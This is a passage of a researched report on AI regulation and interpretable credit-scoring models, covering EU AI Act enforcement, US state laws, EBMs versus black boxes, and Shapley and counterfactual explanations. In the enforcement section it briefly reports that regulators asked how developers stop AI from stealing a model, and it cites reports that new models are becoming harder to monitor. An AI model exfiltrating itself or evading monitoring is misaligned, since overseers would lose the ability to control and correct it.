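| Size | No duties | EU: technical documentation, information for downstream firms, copyright policy, training-data summary and the systemic-risk duties. SB 53 and RAISE: none until it plans a model above 10²⁶ operations | EU: none as a model provider. SB 53 and RAISE: none |
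| Decisions about people | Colorado, from January 2027: notices to applicants, three years of records, corrections and human review. EU, from December 2027: technical documentation, logs, instructions for use, declaration of conformity and rights assessment | Colorado: none if it neither markets nor permits the model for such decisions | Colorado: none for routine customer service |
| Contact with the public | No duties under Article 50 or AB 2013 | EU: AI notice and content marking. AB 2013: training-data statement | EU: AI notice and content marking. AB 2013: probably a training-data statement |
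| Main EU enforcer | National authority | AI Office | National authority |

The last row follows the division of work in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models, any system whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems.

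### Enforcement so far

The EU's rules for general-purpose models applied for a year before the AI Office could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, require corrective measures, have a model withdrawn from the market and impose fines. Fines are capped at €15 million for a provider with a turnover of up to €500 million, but a provider with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million. In California, the maximum penalty of $1 million for a violation is always less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

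The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the recipients, but told Euractiv that they included some developers of the most advanced models (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission asked these developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release. It did not write to all providers, because it had already been in close contact with some.

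The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. According to Virkkunen, these developers had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. A company that ignores a first request can receive a second, and then a fine if it still doesn't answer.

Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, infers that the Office expects providers to have already checked which tier they are in, drafted their documentation, appointed an EU representative and either signed the code or complied in another way. Mätzler's firm represents providers, so it has first-hand knowledge but also an interest in clients taking the requests seriously. WSGR recommends deciding in advance who will answer such requests and who will check the answers, because an inaccurate reply can itself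 lead to a fine.

In November the Commission put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after a series of safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Firms that build on general-purpose models, including smaller ones, can also report the model's provider through a channel the AI Office has opened. The customer-service firm could complain there if a provider withheld information the law requires it to share, although an open-source provider below the systemic-risk tier may not have to share any.

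### Will the American state laws last?

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress could override one or a court could strike one down.

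In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the bill as targeting laws on AI development. If so, it would threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act more than Colorado's duties for lenders, which cover the use of AI. Congress has not passed it, and in November the Democrats won both chambers. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since December 2025 (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

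A federal court blocked an earlier version of Colorado's law on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and the state replaced that law in May. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, still described enforcement as suspended in October, but the lawsuit challenged the old law, so the lender should plan for 1 January.

A federal override would not save the language-model company much work. The company would still have to produce documentation for the EU, and it would need most of the records behind a Californian transparency report anyway.

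### Are mandates worth it?

California's legislators argued that the major developers had started publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public. Similarly, disclosure of training data fell among downloaded open models while it was voluntary, though changes in which models were popular may explain part of the fall.

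The EU's mandate has not solved the problem either, judging by the AI Accountability Lab's list of missing summaries. However, nobody could impose a fine during the mandate's first year. The period since August, when fines became possible, is a better test, but it is too short to judge.

Businesses object first to the cost. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complains on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado has published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs. The Chamber also wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The attorney general has offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", and the Chamber points out that this offer does not bind future decisions. The request for more time seems fair, since companies can hardly build a process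 around rules they haven't seen.

The cost objection is weaker against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because few companies can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. Under both laws, a company can also use a system card or model card instead of a separate transparency report. The Commission says that signing its code reduces the administrative burden, though it has an interest in more companies signing. The cost objection is strongest for a small lender in Colorado, which has no exemption for small companies.

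Overlap between laws is a more technical problem. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups told Colorado its draft rules may conflict with existing laws. Legislators have removed some of the duplication through the single refusal letter in Colorado and the nearly identical reports in California and New York. Both of those states can also accept federal incident reporting in place of their own if it is at least as strict. Where differences remain, a developer can usually follow the stricter rule, which is inconvenient but workable. For example, it can report every incident within 72 hours.

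The objection that companies will just tick boxes is harder to answer. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, points out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. California penalises large developers for materially misleading statements and for failing to follow their own frameworks. But the second penalty gives a company a reason to promise little, because nobody can easily show that it broke a vague commitment.

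Regulators therefore need enough staff to check whether the documents are accurate. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter. The report found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models by 2030. Colorado's legislature gave its Department of Law $46,190 for the new law's first budget year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post.

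## Choosing between an interpretable model and a black box

None of these laws requires a lender to use a particular type of model. The lender can realistically choose an interpretable model because its data come in a table with one row per customer, and simple models often work well on tables. Employers, insurers and many hospitals have the same choice when they score people from tables, but developers of language models do not.

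### Models that a person can follow

A scorecard adds up points for each fact, as in the lender's earlier example. Lenders usually get the points from a logistic regression, a linear model that predicts the log-odds of an outcome, by rescaling and rounding its weights. Log-odds are another way of writing a probability p:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and smaller probabilities have negative log-odds. The model works in log-odds because they can take any value, whereas a sum of probabilities could be below 0% or above 100%.

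A decision tree sorts people by their answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. The lender's tree might use whether an applicant has paid late in the past year and, if so, whether their debts exceed 40% of their income. The applicant's score is the share of past customers with the same answers who defaulted. Everyone with the same answers therefore gets the same score, however much they differ in other ways. Most people can follow three or four questions, but longer trees become unreadable. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, allowed at most six questions in a row because deeper trees typically have hundreds or thousands of branching points.

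The explainable boosting machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research, is a more flexible relative of the scorecard. It has a learned curve for each input where the scorecard has a fixed weight:

log-odds of default = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant, each f is the curve for one input x, and the final sum covers a few selected pairs of inputs. A curve can show, for example, that debt hardly matters up to 30% of income and then matters a great deal. A pair term can show that late payments are a worse sign in someone with high debts. Statisticians call models of this form generalised additive models and have used them since the 1980s.

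Suppose the lender's EBM has no pair terms and gives one applicant these values:

| Term | Contribution to the log-odds of default |
|---|---|
| Constant | −2.0 |
| High debt | +0.9 |
| Late payments | +0.6 |
| Job tenure | −0.3 |
| Total | −0.8 |

The lender converts the total back into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^0.8) ≈ 0.31

The applicant has a 31% estimated risk of default, and the lender refuses anyone at 25% or above. If the curve adds 0 for people who have never paid late, the same applicant without the late payments would have a total of −1.4, which is a risk of about 20%, and would get the loan. The lender can put this explanation in the refusal letter without using a post-hoc method, as it can with the scorecard.

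The 0.6 changes the percentage by different amounts for different applicants, even if they have the same payment record. It adds 11 percentage points to this applicant's risk, but only about 2 points for an applicant whose total risk is 5%. A letter that says "late payments add 11 points to your risk" is therefore true only for this applicant.

### How an EBM learns its curves

Training starts with a flat curve for each input. The procedure takes the first input and fits a very small decision tree that uses only that input to predict the model's remaining errors. It adds a fraction of the tree's output to the input's curve, recalculates the errors and moves on to the next input. It cycles through the inputs this way, often for hundreds of rounds. Since each tree uses a single input, the trees for each input add up to one step-shaped curve, which the lender can store as a lookup table.

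The procedure then searches for pairs of inputs that explain some of the remaining errors and fits a term for each of the most useful pairs. An EBM is also an average of several models trained on different samples of the data, which makes the curves more stable (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025, *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*). The spread between those models gives the lender error bars for each curve. Wide bars at the far end of the debt curve, for instance, would indicate that few past customers had debts that high.

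XGBoost and LightGBM, two widely used black-box methods, also add up many small trees that correct earlier errors. Their trees can combine any number of inputs, so nobody can separate the result into one curve per input. An EBM is a boosted-tree model that restricts how inputs combine, and the lender needs to know how much accuracy is lost as a result. The loss should be largest where the outcome depends on combinations of many inputs, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), which also notes that additive models remain competitive on small datasets.

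### How much accuracy the lender gives up

The makers of the EBM software publish a benchmark in which an EBM performs at least as well as XGBoost. Liyanage and Thayasivam reproduce three of its results, measured by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The EBM scored 0.928 against XGBoost's 0.927 on income data and 0.898 against 0.851 on heart disease, and both scored 0.981 on card fraud. Three datasets from the developer's own documentation are weak evidence, but larger studies have found similar results.

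Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 datasets. They used 68,500 model runs to find good settings for each model, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability for tabular data. A black box therefore doesn't always perform better. The conclusion doesn't establish how much performance a developer gives up by choosing an additive model on datasets where the black box performs better.

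That loss varies widely. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) tested simple models and black boxes on seven datasets. The table shows macro F1 scores for five of them. Macro F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and gives rare and common classes equal weight. A perfect score is 1.

| Dataset | Rows | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 1,000 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
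| Income | 48,842 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 |
| Customers leaving a bank | 10,000 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Phases of hand gestures | 9,873 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |
| Car ratings | 1,728 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 |

On the credit data, logistic regression is 0.015 behind XGBoost. That gap may well be due to chance, because scores varied by up to 0.032 between test rounds on some datasets. On the car ratings, logistic regression performs badly, but a decision tree recovers most of the difference, so the problem is logistic regression's straight-line form rather than interpretability itself. Neither simple model comes close on the hand gestures. Elhadri and colleagues did not test an EBM, which would probably have done better than logistic regression on several of these datasets.

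A developer who has decided to use an interpretable model still has to choose which kind. Billa and colleagues tested twelve methods on 216 real datasets. Five of the methods were used only to predict a number, three only to sort cases into two classes, and four for both. They tuned each method separately for each dataset, which took more than 700,000 training runs.

For predicting numbers, the methods ranked in a clear order, with EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, at the top. There was no such order for classification, the lender's task. EBMs had a slight edge and naive Bayes, an old statistical method, did poorly, but the other methods' results overlapped. Knowing a dataset's size, class balance and other features did not help to predict which method would do best, so the lender has to try several.

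Some interpretable models also take longer to train. A method that searches for the smallest accurate decision tree took about 100 times as long as ordinary tree training, though its trees were much smaller. Billa and colleagues call this an "interpretability tax", but the extra time would matter little to a lender that retrains its model a few times a year. Their study compared interpretable models only with each other, so it can't show how much accuracy they lose to black boxes.

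### Tabular foundation models have widened the gap

Since 2025 the strongest competitors have been tabular foundation models, which developers train in advance on huge numbers of tables, often artificial ones. A lender gives such a model its table of past customers along with a new applicant, and the model predicts the outcome without further training. It works much like a language model that picks up a task from examples in the prompt, and it is just as hard to interpret.

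TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets, ranks methods by Elo, the rating system used in chess. The difference between two ratings gives the chance that one method beats the other on a dataset. A random forest (a black box made of many trees) with default settings is fixed at 1,000, according to *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026), a report on one of the foundation models. The results below are for the 38 classification datasets and come from a leaderboard dated 31 October 2026, which *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces in full. "Shortfall" is my label for what the benchmark calls improvability, which is how much lower the best method's error was than the given method's on each dataset, on average.

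| Method | Type | Elo | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | Tabular foundation model | 1,929 | 4% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,416 | 19% |
| EBM | Interpretable | 1,302 | 22% |
| Linear model | Interpretable | 1,070 | 32% |

On these ratings, an EBM would beat LightGBM on about one dataset in three, and the two are close in average error. It would beat LimiX-2 on about one dataset in forty. The 22% shortfall is large enough to matter. If an EBM had an AUROC of 0.80, the best method for that dataset would have about 0.84. The EBM and LightGBM figures are for combinations of several tuned versions. A lender that wants one set of curves would use a single tuned EBM, which scored 1,268.

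Across all datasets, the top method's lead over the EBM grew from 277 points in the original *TabArena* (2025) paper to 703 points in October 2026. Elo ratings depend on which methods are compared, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable, but the change is too large to ignore. Kruschel and colleagues did their work before most of these models existed, so their conclusion may no longer hold against the best black boxes.

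The lender's gap may be smaller than the one on the leaderboard. Cheng and colleagues also report results from BeyondArena, a suite of 142 datasets in which some tests use later periods or unfamiliar groups. Those tests are closer to lending, where a model trained on past customers scores future ones. The best foundation model's lead over LightGBM in classification was about half as large on BeyondArena as on TabArena. The BeyondArena ranking doesn't include an EBM. Cheng and colleagues work for a company that is ranking its own model, but that model came 11th on TabArena, so the table does little to promote it.

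A tabular foundation model also makes record-keeping harder. Its prediction depends on the customer table it receives, so a lender that wants to reproduce a refusal three years later must store that exact table as well as the model.

In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) tried to make a tabular foundation model easier to inspect by changing its final step so that each prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes. It performed about as well as other tabular foundation models on 55 datasets. A loan officer could see which past customers counted most towards an applicant's score, but not why the model rated those customers as similar to the applicant, or what the applicant would have to change to improve the score.

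### Should accuracy or interpretability come first?

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), by Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, argues that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions where possible, instead of explaining a black box afterwards. A post-hoc explanation may not match how the model reached its decision, and a person denied a loan or their liberty because of the model needs the real reason.

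They also deny that interpretability generally reduces accuracy. Benchmarks use fixed datasets, so they can't measure the improvement when a developer who can see how a model works notices an error in the data, fixes it and trains a better model. If the debt curve suddenly dropped at exactly zero, for example, the lender might discover that a branch had been entering zero for "unknown". This argument seems strong, but their claim that on tabular data "most machine learning algorithms tend to perform similarly" has held up less well.

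Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in the 2019 article *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that where people's knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful testing of a model's accuracy can matter more than an account of how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, and medicine has often gone wrong by trusting plausible theories over clinical trials. London warns that insisting on explanations could mean choosing a model that harms more patients.

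Rudin and London disagree partly about whether interpretable models are less accurate than black boxes. If an interpretable model is just as accurate, London has no reason to object to it. With the rise of tabular foundation models, more developers will find a real difference in accuracy, which makes London's question of whether accuracy should outweigh interpretability more pressing.

But London's argument depends on good testing, which is difficult in lending. A lender has no repayment history for the people it refused, so it can measure accuracy only on the kinds of customer it accepted in the past. It can't fully validate an EBM either, but it can read the curves to see how the model treats unfamiliar applicants. That favours Rudin's position for lending. London's is stronger for a medical test whose results doctors can later check for nearly every patient.

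Rudin's position also assumes that people can use what an interpretable model shows them. Bell and colleagues tested this in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), a user study in two areas of public policy. They measured both how well people could work out what a model was doing and how well they felt they understood it. They found that black-box models could be as easy to explain as interpretable ones. One possible reason they give is that extra information about a model confused people.

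This is a good reason not to send applicants a page of curves, but it doesn't make a post-hoc explanation faithful. A complaints handler can check an EBM's sum line by line even if the applicant never looks at it.

### A procedure for choosing

The lender can settle much of this with its own data. It first sets aside a test set, ideally its most recent customers whose loans have run long enough to show whether they repaid. It then trains models on the older customers, starting with a scorecard and a short tree, then an EBM, first without pair terms and then with them, and finally boosted trees and a tabular foundation model. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends a similar progression from simple to complex, because it shows how much each step improves the predictions.

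A fair comparison requires tuning each model with similar care. Billa and colleagues note that an earlier study rated EBMs below a rival interpretable method, and attribute this to the study's EBM settings, which allowed no pair terms. A team that spends a month tuning its boosted trees and an afternoon on its EBM will make the same kind of mistake.

Suppose the lender's test set has 10,000 customers, and the final choice is between an EBM and boosted trees. The lender lets each model approve the 8,000 customers it considers safest:

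| | EBM | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by both models | 7,700, of whom 420 defaulted | The same 7,700 |
| Approved by this model only | 300, of whom 60 defaulted | 300, of whom 36 defaulted |
| Total defaults | 480 | 456 |

The boosted trees avoid 24 defaults. Only the 600 customers on whom the models disagree affect this difference, so the lender can calculate an approximate 95% interval from them:

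24 ± 1.96 × √(300 × 0.20 × 0.80 + 300 × 0.12 × 0.88) ≈ 24 ± 17.5

The true difference is probably between 6.5 and 41.5 defaults per 10,000 applications. If the interval had included zero, the lender would have had no good evidence that the black box was better and could have chosen the EBM without further calculation. The interval accounts only for chance in the selection of customers for the test set, so the lender should also retrain both models a few times to see how much the result changes.

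If each default costs $4,000, the boosted trees save about $96,000 per 10,000 applications compared with the EBM, with a range from $26,000 to $166,000. But they also need a post-hoc explanation method, regular tests of its faithfulness and more staff time for disputes. If this costs $150,000 a year, a lender with 10,000 applications a year should keep the EBM. With 100,000 applications, the expected saving is $960,000 and even the low estimate is $260,000, so the boosted trees are the better financial choice. A black box is more often worth the money for large lenders, because the saving grows with each application while much of the cost of explanation is fixed.

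The choice also affects applicants. Both models approve 8,000 people, so the black box's 24 fewer defaults mean 24 more loans to people who will repay. If the lender chooses the EBM, it will refuse loans to 24 more people who would have repaid. Other applicants benefit from the EBM because an exact reason for a decision lets them spot an error in their record. The lender can estimate from past disputes how many people this would help, and should consider both numbers alongside the financial ones.

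Finally, the lender writes down what it chose and why:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Chosen model | EBM with 14 inputs and three pair terms |
| Alternatives | Scorecard, short tree, boosted trees, tabular foundation model; settings and code on file |
| Result | Boosted trees avoided 24 more defaults in 10,000 loans (95% interval 6.5 to 41.5) |
| Price | About $96,000 a year in extra defaults, against $150,000 to explain and check the boosted trees |
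| Effect on applicants | 24 more creditworthy people refused; estimated number of data errors found through exact reasons |
| Reason to reconsider | More than 15,000 applications a year, or a larger gap at the next retraining |
| Responsible | Names of the person who decided and the person who checked the figures, with dates |

This takes an hour or so while the results are fresh.

### How interpretable models mislead

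Correlated inputs can mislead someone reading an EBM, just as they can with a linear model. Suppose most of the lender's customers with high debts also pay late. The data then show that the two together add about 1.5 to the log-odds, but provide little evidence for how to divide that between them. The first EBM gave 0.9 to debt and 0.6 to late payments. Another, trained on a slightly different sample, might give 0.5 to debt and 1.0 to late payments. Both put the applicant's risk at 31%, but a refusal letter based on the first would give debt as the main reason, while one based on the second would give late payments.

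Training on one input at a time reduces this problem, according to Liyanage and Thayasivam, but it can't add information that is missing from the data. The lender can retrain the model on 20 random samples of its customers and count how often the main reason for a refusal stays the same. If two inputs keep alternating as the main reason, the lender can treat them as a single reason in its letters.

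Proxies are harder to see, because an input's curve can look just as reasonable when the input stands in for something the lender must not use, as years in a job can for age. Liyanage and Thayasivam tuned an EBM on income data to reduce the difference between men's and women's predictions. The input "sex" fell from fourth to tenth in importance, with almost no change in AUROC. But the same data include marital status and family relationship, with values such as "husband" and "wife", so a model can rely less on the "sex" column and still treat men and women differently. The lender has to compare approval rates and errors between groups directly, even if the curves look reasonable.

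A model designed to be interpretable can still have too many terms for a person to follow. Elhadri and colleagues' model, XNNTab, is a neural network that expresses each prediction as a weighted sum of learned features, each described by short rules. It nearly matched XGBoost on the credit data, but a reader would have to inspect 19 rules on average to understand one decision. On a dataset about forest cover, the average was 115. An EBM can also grow large, since 30 inputs allow for 30 curves and 435 pairs. The lender should limit the number of terms before training and check how the limit affects accuracy. Dropping terms sometimes causes no clear loss. In Billa and colleagues' tests on predicting numbers, a linear method that removes weak inputs was not significantly less accurate than ordinary linear regression.

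Some models that their developers describe as interpretable also have a part that nobody can read. Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken (2025), in *Beyond Black-Box Predictions*, add a neural network to the usual curves to capture complex combinations of inputs:

prediction = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ) + G(x₁, …, xₙ)

The curves show the effect of each input alone, so they may not explain the refusal if G adds 1.2 to an applicant's log-odds. XNNTab has a related weakness, because its rules only approximately describe what the network has learned. For selected features in the income data, the rules covered between 24% and 82% of the cases that strongly activated the feature. A lender buying an "interpretable" model can test that claim by asking the vendor to recalculate one applicant's score by hand, using only the terms a person can read.

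## Explaining a single decision

A lender with an EBM can take its reasons for a refusal straight from the terms the model adds up. A larger lender that has chosen boosted trees needs a separate method to work out the reasons. Applicants have the same legal rights in both cases. EU and US rules favour different kinds of explanation, so the lender should know what applicants can demand before it picks a method.

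### What applicants can demand in the EU

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract that would have cost €10 a month, because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had used an automated assessment to rate her credit too poor. When she asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had calculated her score, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that indicated very good credit. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling because they thought the company had already told her enough.

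She sued again, and the Vienna court asked the EU's highest court what the company had to provide. An expert in the Vienna case wanted her to have the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, so that they can contest decisions based on it. A company does not meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, since neither is concise and intelligible. It also cannot refuse on the grounds that the calculation is too complicated to explain. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed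 the result.

A lender that sent an applicant every curve in its EBM would describe the model completely and accurately but still fail this test. A lender with a black box would not be describing the principles "actually applied" if its post-hoc method produced a readable list of reasons that didn't match the model's calculation.

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that wants to withhold information on this ground must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when a trade secret was involved. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), confirms that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exception. A developer can prepare by writing a full explanation for the authority and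 another for applicants that leaves out the details the developer wants to protect.

This right covers decisions that are solely automated and have legal or similarly serious effects. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that in 2023 the Court ruled that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. A firm that sells scores may therefore have to give explanations to people who have never heard of it.

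The AI Act adds a right for cases in which a human makes the final decision. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, as amended in July 2026, people can ask the deployer of most kinds of high-risk system what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The decision must significantly affect them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The accompanying recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is slightly narrower and refers to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output. The right applies only where no other EU law already provides it.

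Article 86 will have no practical effect for applicants until December 2027, because no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules start then, as the Commission explained when it proposed the delay (the slides are in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025)). Once the article takes effect, a lender that bought its model will depend on the vendor, which has to supply what the lender needs for an explanation but doesn't answer applicants itself, according to agentliability-eu's compliance guide *EU AI Act Article 86*. The lender should ask for this material before it signs the contract.

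### What applicants can demand in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require American lenders to give the specific, principal reasons for refusing credit. According to the text quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*, a lender can't merely cite its internal policy or tell applicants their score was too low. But it needn't explain how or why a fact counted against them. The regulation's appendix, which CustomsMobile reproduces, allows a lender to write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

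The rule requires less explanation than the EU Court does, since an applicant may learn which facts mattered without learning what would have changed the decision. But it covers more decisions, because it applies whether a person or a model made them.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, applied this to AI in a 2022 circular, telling lenders that they could not use an algorithm so complex that they were unable to give specific reasons. In a second circular, it reminded them that the reasons must accurately describe the factors they had considered (CFPB, 2023). The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*; Forvis Mazars, *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements*, 2025). The withdrawal did not repeal the regulation, and the National Consumer Law Center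 has a guide advising lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court (NCLC, 2025).

The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself, with effect from 21 July 2026. The agency's summary, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), lists three areas of change, and notices of refusal are not among them. One change removes disparate impact from the regulation. This is the legal theory under which a neutral-looking policy can be unlawful because it harms one group more than others. Two organisations have sued to reverse the changes, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

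From January 2027, Colorado's law will go further than the federal rule by requiring banks to show customers all the data that AI used in refusing them (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). The state has adopted its detailed rules, which also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026).

A lender that operates in all these places can write one letter with three parts: the data it used, the main reasons in order of importance, and a change that would have led to approval. The lender retrieves the data from storage. For a black-box model, it can rank the reasons with Shapley values and find the change with a counterfactual search.

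### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a group's winnings among its members according to what each had contributed. The widely used method SHAP applies the same idea to a model, with inputs as the members and the prediction as the winnings. The credit for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that doesn't include i, |S| is the size of that set, and v(S) is the model's average prediction given only the inputs in S. The sum runs over every possible S. In words, the method adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order, measures how much the prediction changes when i is added, and averages those changes.

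Suppose the lender's boosted trees use two inputs, high debt (A) and late payments (B). The estimated risk of default is 0.10 with neither, 0.20 with A alone, 0.16 with B alone and 0.40 with both.

| Order | Change when A joins | Change when B joins |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 |
| B, then A | 0.40 − 0.16 = 0.24 | 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.06 |
| Average | 0.17 | 0.13 |

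The method attributes 0.17 to debt and 0.13 to late payments. Together they account for the full 0.30 difference between the starting risk and the applicant's risk, so the lender can rank its reasons without leaving any out.

These credits do not measure how much the risk would fall if the applicant fixed the problem. With a clean payment record, the model would have predicted a risk of 0.20, below the lender's limit of 0.25, and the lender would have approved the loan. Subtracting the 0.13 credited to late payments gives 0.27, which is over the limit. The results differ because debt and late payments together add 0.14 more risk than the sum of their separate effects. The method splits this extra risk equally between the two, but a clean payment record would remove all of it.

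The number of possible sets doubles with each input, from 4 for two inputs to 16,384 for fourteen. Software can calculate the values exactly and quickly for tree models, but for many other models it has to estimate them from a sample of sets, so two runs can give slightly different answers. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes slow calculation as one of the main obstacles for banks and hospitals with large amounts of data.

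LIME, another common method, creates many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, runs them through the model and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula's weights serve as the explanation. The formula approximates the model only near this applicant, and it depends on how the user defines "near".

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar applicant whom the lender would have approved. The software searches for the version x′ of the applicant x that

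minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) < 0.25

where f is the model's estimated risk and d measures the size of the change. In the example above, the search would find two answers. The lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had not paid late (0.20), or if the debts had been normal (0.16). This is the type of explanation that the EU Court suggested, and it avoids the subtraction error because the software actually runs the altered application through the model.

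The difficulty is in choosing d, which measures the size of a change. Someone has to decide whether an extra year in a job is a bigger change than $200 less debt a month, and a different scale can produce a different answer. The lender should make that choice openly, before release, rather than leave it to the software's default settings.

A small change on this scale may also be impossible for the applicant. Nobody can become younger or undo a late payment from last spring. Some changes are possible separately but not together. If the software suggests an income $5,000 higher with the same four years in the job, an applicant who changes employer to earn more will reset those four years to zero. Other changes take so long that the lender will have retrained its model by then, and the promised approval may no longer hold.

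The lender can reduce these problems by marking, before the search, which inputs are fixed, which can change in only one direction, and which must change together. If no permitted change leads to approval, the letter should say so. The lender may want to run one search with all inputs free to change, for applicants who dispute their record, and another with only the inputs a person can change, for applicants who want to reapply.

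### Why two correct methods can give different reasons

Suppose a third input, time in the job, also matters. High debt or late payments raise the risk from 10% to 30%, but having both is no worse than having one. A short time in the job adds 5 percentage points in every case, so an applicant with all three problems has a risk of 35%. The lender could rank the reasons by Shapley value, or by how much the risk falls when it replaces one input with a normal value.

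| Input | Shapley value | Fall in risk when only this input changes |
|---|---|---|
| High debt | 10 points | 0 points |
| Late payments | 10 points | 0 points |
| Short time in job | 5 points | 5 points |

The applicant's short time in the job is the least important reason by Shapley value and the only reason by the other method. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. A letter that gave the job as the main reason would be badly misleading, because the risk would still be 30% if the applicant had been in the job longer. The applicant would have to fix both the debt and the late payments to get the loan.

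Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found in 2022 that such disagreements were common in practice, and that data scientists had no principled way to settle them. Garouani and colleagues report that there is still no measure that can establish which of two similar methods is more useful for a given purpose. Ramachandram and colleagues write that few laws define what makes an explanation sufficient or specify how to evaluate one. They cite a 2023 review in which 58% of studies of explainable AI included a quantitative evaluation, though many would not have met financial regulators' standards.

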